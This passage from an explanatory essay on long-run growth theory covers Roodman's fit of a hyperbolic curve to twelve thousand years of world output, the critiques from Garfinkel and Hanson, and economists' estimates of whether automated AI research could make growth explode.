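At the suggestion of the economist Robert Lucas, he combined ancient and modern evidence to find both values. Over most of history, B was about 1, so λ − (1−α)(1−φ) = 1. In modern economies, technology grew by about 2% a year and population by 1%, so λ/(1−φ) = 2. With α at two-thirds, this gives φ = 2/5 and λ = 6/5. Doubling the population would then multiply research output by 2.3, perhaps because larger populations allow more specialisation and intellectual contact. The calculation assumes that modern growth had settled at its long-run rate, an assumption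 Jones later disputed.

### Reinvesting in everything

Roodman extended the loop to capital and skills. In his model, society reinvests part of its output in technology (A), capital (K), population (P) and human capital (H), which means skills and education. Each also wears out, dies or becomes obsolete at a constant rate. His illustrative production equation is

Y = A × K^0.3 × P^0.3 × H^0.3

The missing 0.1 belongs to natural resources, which are fixed. Better technology leads parents to have fewer children but educate them more, and with his parameters the two effects on output cancel out.

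In Roodman's model, research uses output as its input, so new technology is proportional to A^(φ_A) × Y. Output is itself proportional to A when the other factors are constant, so the total exponent on A is 1 + φ_A. This total corresponds to Jones's φ, which makes φ_A equal to Jones's φ minus 1. For illustration, Roodman set φ_A at −0.5, which is equivalent to the φ of 0.5 that Jones used in a 2001 simulation of growth since 25,000 BC.

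Roodman derived his condition for instability with matrix algebra, but a shortcut gives the same threshold. Suppose capital, population and skills each settle at the level where reinvestment just covers losses. All three are then proportional to output, apart from the two effects that cancel. Leaving out constants, Y = A × Y^0.9, so Y = A^10. New technology is therefore proportional to A^(φ_A + 10), and growth explodes if this exponent is above 1, or equivalently if φ_A is above −9.

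Steady growth requires an exponent of exactly 1. Growth accelerates if the exponent is even slightly higher and fades if it is slightly lower. Solow's model avoids this requirement because at least one input grows at a constant rate set outside the model, and the others adjust to it. A model in which every input depends on output has no such rate to keep growth steady.

The model can still produce long periods of near-stagnation. Roodman ran two simulations in which population starts at 1 and the other three inputs start at a much lower level. When that level was 0.03107, losses outpaced reinvestment and the economy stayed in a poverty trap. When it was 0.03117, the economy remained almost static for a long time and then exploded around 1800. All the growing inputs reach infinity at the same moment, so near that moment a single hyperbolic equation approximates each of them. This is part of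 Roodman's justification for fitting one equation to GWP.

Roodman tested whether ideas are now too hard to find for an explosion by recalculating Bloom and colleagues' estimate, measuring research by spending instead of the number of researchers. He obtained a φ_A of −3.0, far above the threshold of −9.

That margin depends on population and skills growing with output. With the power of 10, doubling technology eventually raises output about a thousandfold, mostly because population and skills also rise enormously. But the demographic transition has broken the link between output and population, and Romer pointed out that each person has only so many years to learn. If population and skills are constant and output can buy only capital and technology, then Y = A × Y^0.3, so Y is roughly A^1.43. The threshold for φ_A rises to −0.43. The estimate of −3.0 is then far too low for an explosion,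 and even Roodman's illustrative −0.5 is slightly too low.

### Population growth as the anchor

Jones argued in 2003 that population growth is the most plausible source of steady economic growth, because reproduction is naturally exponential, with each generation producing the next in proportion to its own size. Roodman considers this sensible but says it does not fit US history well. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person grew fairly steadily, averaging 1.7% a year.

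In Jones's model, income growth need not closely follow population growth, because the number of researchers can grow faster than the population for a long time. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021), Jones argues that US growth has exceeded its long-run rate for more than 50 years because more people went to university, a larger share of the world's workers did research, and less talent was wasted. In *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, a list of his work with abstracts, he attributes up to 75% of US growth over half a century to such temporary changes. None of them can continue forever, so growth should eventually slow. In standard models, living standards stagnate if world population shrinks.

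This answers Roodman's objection only if the temporary gains offset slowing population growth closely enough to keep the trend almost straight. In 1995, Jones had argued against rival models because they needed offsetting changes of this kind, which he called an "astonishing coincidence". Neither he nor Roodman has a simple explanation for two centuries of steady growth.

### Researchers that output can buy

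Extra output no longer leads to many extra people, but it can still be spent on computers. If AI systems running on those computers can do research, extra output again leads to extra researchers. In the extreme case, if machines could do everything that people do in both production and research, capital's exponent in Roodman's equation would rise from 0.3 to 0.9, and the threshold for φ_A would return to −9.

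AI research could also have its own, shorter feedback loop. More efficient software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, which then improve the software further. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares these efficiency gains to population growth in Jones's model. Without them, the number of AI researchers on a given set of computers is fixed, and growth fades.

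Suppose A now stands for software efficiency, and AI systems do all the research, with their number proportional to A. Then A increases at a rate proportional to A^(φ+λ), and its growth explodes if φ + λ is above 1. Researchers usually state this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/(1−φ) is the return to research effort, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

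In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. The φ of −2.1 for the US economy gives an r of only 0.32 if λ is 1. If r stayed at Ho and Whitfill's levels after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues stress that the data are limited and the uncertainty is substantial.

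People still do part of the work, so the current loop is weaker. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a condition with the same structure as the one for a Malthusian economy. The direct effect of better algorithms on further progress, plus their effect through more capable AI systems, must exceed 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the increase at 9% since coding agents appeared, but the figure has been rising. The estimate is compatible with an r above 1, because r describes what would happen after full automation.

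Even then, software might not be enough, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody yet knows whether they have to. Training runs can also take three months or more, regardless of how many AI researchers there are.

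The same problem applies to the economy as a whole. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call tasks that are essential but slow to improve "weak links". If a project has ten equally long stages and AI makes nine of them instantaneous, the project takes a tenth of the time, and further improvement in those nine stages saves no more. Automation still accounts for around half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti. But Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

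The resulting forecasts depend heavily on how fast that happens. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites projections by Jones and Tonetti in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might not be detectable until after 2100. *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), by the blogger Bayesian Investor, reports that annual growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he expects automation sooner. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and others in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research overcomes such bottlenecks. There are still no data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they will hold back the rest.

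## Fitting one accelerating curve to history

Growth theory does not determine the value of the scale effect, B, because B depends on land's share of output, the returns to research and whether extra output still leads to extra people. Roodman therefore estimated it from history. He measured the size of the world economy by its output instead of its population. He also replaced Kremer's regression with a model in which each chance event affects all later growth.

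### Twelve thousand years of output

Roodman chose output because he considered it a better indicator of the capacity to innovate. He preferred to start in 10,000 BC because earlier figures are especially conjectural. Starting then also avoids the period before language, which he thinks changed how ideas spread.

GWP is population multiplied by income per person. Roodman took population figures from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas up to 1400, and then mainly from the economic historian Angus Maddison. Maddison also supplied income estimates for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 onwards. For 10,000 BC, Roodman assumed an income of $400 a year, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. For the dates in between, he assumed that income rose and fell with population.

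| Year | Population (millions) | Income per person (1990 dollars) | GWP (billions of 1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 400 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 168 | 467 | 78 |
| 1500 | 438 | 625 | 274 |
| 1820 | 1,042 | 712 | 741 |
| 1950 | 2,528 | 2,104 | 5,318 |
| 2019 | 7,620 | 9,663 | 73,640 |

Between 10,000 BC and 1820, population grew about 260-fold, while income per person did not even double. For most of its length, the output series therefore mainly reflects population and shares the weaknesses of the ancient population estimates. McEvedy and Jones joked that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

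De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, built an earlier GWP series differently, by inferring income from population growth. He found that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, and he assumed that the same relationship held in earlier times. He also multiplied the growth in income since 1800 by four, because about three-quarters of modern spending goes on goods that did not exist then. His preferred estimate of income per person in 10,000 BC is $93, or $344 without this adjustment.

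Roodman rejected both steps. The relationship between income and population growth comes from a time when the world was leaving its Malthusian state, so it may not apply to the millennia before. It also implies that income rose between the years 1 and 1000, whereas Maddison later estimated a slight fall. New goods also appeared before 1800, so adjusting only for the later ones exaggerates the acceleration. Roodman acknowledges a similar flaw in his own interpolation, which makes income fall in the century of the Black Death, when average income in Europe probably rose.

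### Shocks that compound

Kremer's regression treats any growth that population does not explain as a separate random error for each interval. But if growth depends on population size, a plague early in a century shrinks the population and so slows its growth for the rest of the century. An equally severe plague in the last decade leaves little time for this effect. The gains from an early breakthrough can compound in the same way, so very large upward surprises are more common than the regression allows.

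This makes the regression internally inconsistent. If its assumptions hold for five-year steps, the errors from two consecutive steps do not combine into the error assumed for a ten-year step. This matters because Kremer's intervals differ so much in length.

Roodman borrowed a solution from finance, where models of asset prices add a small random movement at every instant. His equation is

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

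Here Y is GWP and dt is a very short time. The first term is the hyperbolic equation, which now represents the reinvestment of output. The second is depreciation, and δ is negative when knowledge and equipment are lost at a constant rate. In the last term, dW is a random shock, equally likely to be positive or negative, and σ sets its strength. Each shock changes Y, and growth continues from the new level, so shocks compound.

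Roodman chose the form of the random term partly for convenience. Writing the equation in terms of Y^(−B) instead of Y, as in the solution of the simple hyperbolic equation, turns it into one that the mathematician William Feller studied in 1951. Roodman could then calculate how probable each GWP figure was, given the one before, and find the parameters that made the whole record most probable. But this form makes B determine both how fast growth accelerates and how the size of the shocks changes with output. He warns that this may misrepresent the randomness of economic history.

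To compare the two methods, Roodman simulated many histories with B set at 0.552 and used each method to estimate B from them. Kremer's method gave estimates with a standard deviation of 0.136, against 0.05 for the new method. Roodman's method was bound to do better because the simulated histories came from his own equation. The test measures how much precision his method gains if that equation is right, but does not test the equation itself.

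### An explosion around 2047

Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from 2019, the median date at which GWP becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. That range covers uncertainty about the median, not the full spread of possible dates. In the fitted model, the probability that GWP never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make the singularity merely possible.

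He also tested how much errors in the ancient data matter. Lowering every GWP figure in line with its uncertainty, by about 63% for the oldest and 1% for the newest, reduced B to 0.49 and moved the median date to 2050. Raising the figures in the same way increased B to 0.62 and moved the date to 2043. Switching to De Long's series, which ends in 2000, made more difference. It gave a median date of 2022, compared with 2031 for his own series ending in the same year.

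The choice of sample matters more than any of these changes. Roodman preferred one observation per decade after 1950, because annual data include short booms and slumps that can hide the long-run tendency to accelerate. The table compares his four samples. The threshold is the level of GWP at which reinvestment balances depreciation.

| Start | Data after 1950 | B | Threshold (billions of dollars) | GWP at start (billions of dollars) | Chance of never exploding, from the start | Median date, from 2019 |
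|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BC | Annual | 0.52 | 0.077 | 0.05 | 98% | 2060 |
| 1 million BC | Every ten years | 0.63 | 0.045 | 0.05 | 61% | 2041 |
| 10,000 BC | Annual | 0.43 | 1.16 | 1.6 | 15% | 2073 |
| 10,000 BC | Every ten years | 0.55 | 0.069 | 1.6 | almost 0% | 2047 |

In the first row, the economy starts below the threshold, so it usually shrinks, and only a lucky run of shocks lets it take off. In the last row, it starts at more than 20 times the threshold and eventually takes off. The probabilities in between are very uncertain. The 61%, for example, has a standard error of 51 percentage points.

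The 98% implies that human civilisation was a very unlikely accident. Roodman notes that this could be true, since only a species that had been lucky could write a paper about it. But he also suggests the model is incomplete, because it has no Malthusian mechanism to keep a small population near a stable level and uses the same parameters before and after the development of language.

### Why B fell by half

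Roodman's B is about half the size of the earlier estimates.

| Estimate | Quantity | Period | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population | 1 to 1958 | 1.01 |
| Kremer, main estimate | Population | From 1 million BC | 1.03 |
| Kremer, ending in 1960 | Population | 1 million BC to 1960 | 1.22 |
| Roodman | Population | 10,000 BC to 2019 | 0.56 |
| Roodman | GWP | 10,000 BC to 2019 | 0.55 |

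Roodman's estimate for population, using the same method and period, is almost identical to his estimate for output. This suggests that the switch to output doesn't explain the difference, although it would be expected to matter. Output has grown far more than population since 1820, so a smaller power of output should be enough to account for the same rise in growth rates.

The method alone is also unlikely to explain the gap, because Kremer's approach overestimated B by only 0.02 on average in the simulations. A more likely reason is that Roodman's data include half a century of slowing population growth. That slowdown also delays the median date for infinite population to 2175.

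The lower estimate still leads to a singularity, but it implies weaker returns to research than a B of 1 would. For an economy in which capital, labour and skills together have constant returns, Roodman derives the approximation φ_A = 2B − 1/(2B), where φ_A measures how existing technology affects the productivity of research spending. This puts φ_A at about 0.2, with a standard error of 0.18, so ideas have not clearly become harder to find over the long run. His figure for the United States since 1930 was −3.0. The two estimates are compatible if research has become harder only recently, but then the long-run estimate is a poor guide to the coming decades.

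### Where history surprised the model

If the model were right, actual GWP would fall above and below its median forecasts in no particular pattern. Roodman tested this by fitting the model only to the data from before each date and then forecasting the next figure. GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecasts, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, even though the later forecasts took the earlier growth into account. All four figures from 1990 to 2019 were unusually low relative to the forecasts.

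Runs of errors in the same direction suggest that the model has the wrong shape, since independent shocks would rarely produce them. A test on the preferred fit also rejects independence (p = 0.007). The nineteenth century looks like a break with the past, and a single smooth curve spreads that change over too long a period.

The most recent forecasts were also too high. With GWP at its 2019 level, the fitted equation gives expected growth of about 7% for 2020, although growth since 2000 had averaged 3.7% a year. World output shrank by about 3% in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, rebounded by more than 6% in 2021, and grew by a little over 3% a year from 2022 to 2025. Total growth over the six years was about 18%, whereas the model's median forecast is a little over 50%.

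Even so, growth this slow has a probability of roughly one in six under the model, because the model's shocks are very large. At the 2019 level of GWP, their standard deviation is about 10 percentage points a year, whereas annual growth in Roodman's data has stayed between about −1% and 7% since 1950. A few more slow years would do little to refute the model, mainly because its shocks are too large for the modern economy.

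The forecast is too high because growth in the model depends on the size of the economy and not on its recent growth rate. In the equation without shocks or depreciation, the time left before the singularity is 1/(B × the current growth rate). With B at 0.55, growth of 7% leaves about 25 years, growth of 3.7% about 50 years, and growth of 2% about 90 years. Correcting only the starting growth rate would move the singularity from the 2040s to around 2070 or later.

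There is also an economic reason to expect slower growth than the model predicts. The model is fitted mostly to centuries in which extra output led to population growth, a link that the demographic transition has since broken. AI systems that do research could restore this feedback loop in another form. The historical curve would then be some guide to how strongly such a loop can accelerate growth, but not to when the loop will restart, because the model assumes it never stopped.

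### Steady acceleration or a few jumps

Roodman's statistical tests reject a constant growth rate but do not test whether growth accelerated steadily or in a few jumps. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argued that a one-off increase in growth around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as steady acceleration. He found most premodern data extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC go back to one speculative paragraph in an earlier book.

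Roodman's population series implies growth of 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1 and 0.064% from then until 1500, which looks like acceleration. If the population in the year 1 were 50% larger than the estimate, the rates would be 0.041% and 0.037%, and the acceleration would disappear. An error of that size is well within the 75% margin that Roodman used for that date. His test of the ancient data does not address such an error, because it moves all the old figures in the same direction.

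In a reply to Garfinkel, one commenter accepted that the data for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show acceleration. But he pointed out that growth in that period was lower than a smooth curve predicts, so discarding the data also removes evidence against steady acceleration. He added that growth clearly kept accelerating after 1500, where the data are better, and that a model with several separate growth rates has more parameters to adjust. Garfinkel's hypothesis of steady acceleration also had growth rising in proportion to output, which means a B of 1, so evidence against it is not necessarily evidence against a B of 0.55. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, a blog post about this debate, calls the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit with accelerating growth.

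Hanson had already fitted a model with jumps in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). He used De Long's series, with different population estimates before 10,000 BC, and described world output as the sum of several exponentials. Each starts small but grows faster than the one before, and eventually dominates the total.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Became dominant |
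|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

The four exponentials had an average error of 1.8%, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. They fitted better partly because each has its own size and growth rate, which makes eight adjustable numbers. Hanson also found it hard to say what the unnamed mode represents. It seems to be there mainly to smooth the transition to industry. He preferred a version that removed this mode and let the other three blend gradually. That version fitted about equally well but also needed eight numbers.

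Jumps do not rule out a future explosion. In Hanson's preferred version, the next mode would have a doubling time of about two weeks if it sped up growth as much as earlier ones had. Roodman points out that an endless series of such modes would also lead to a singularity. Hanson thought it unreasonable to expect an endless series, but considered one more jump possible.

The disagreement is therefore about how to extrapolate. If growth rises smoothly with size, the curve gives a date, but if it rises in rare jumps, two or three past examples are very weak evidence of when the next will come, or whether there will be one. The data support acceleration over the whole period much better than they support any particular path between 10,000 BC and 1500. This makes 2047 much less certain than its margin of 16 years suggests.

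### Infinity as a sign of instability

Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite. Following Johansen and Sornette, he treats a singularity as a sign that a model has left the range where it works, and he looks for what the model omits. One omission is the time it takes people to adopt inventions. In the equation, every discovery spreads and takes effect instantly. Delays would keep output finite, although it could still become enormous. Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of such growth.

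The standard equations also omit nature. The economy depends on energy from the sun and the earth's interior, and production uses up resources that the equations treat as permanent. Roodman modified his simulated economy that exploded around 1800 so that natural resources renew themselves by 0.1% a year but production depletes them. At first the slow growth in resources helps, and takeoff comes about a thousand years earlier. Then the booming economy consumes resources faster than they can recover, and output falls to almost zero because it depends on them.

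The numbers in this simulation are illustrative, and Roodman hopes the scenario is unrealistic. People in the model never respond to scarcity by changing what they consume or switching to cleaner energy. But the simulation shows that an economy's growth can accelerate without output reaching infinity, and that the same feedback can end in collapse. Roodman therefore takes the infinities as a warning that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. He thinks output could someday "spike or plunge or follow a complicated path in between."
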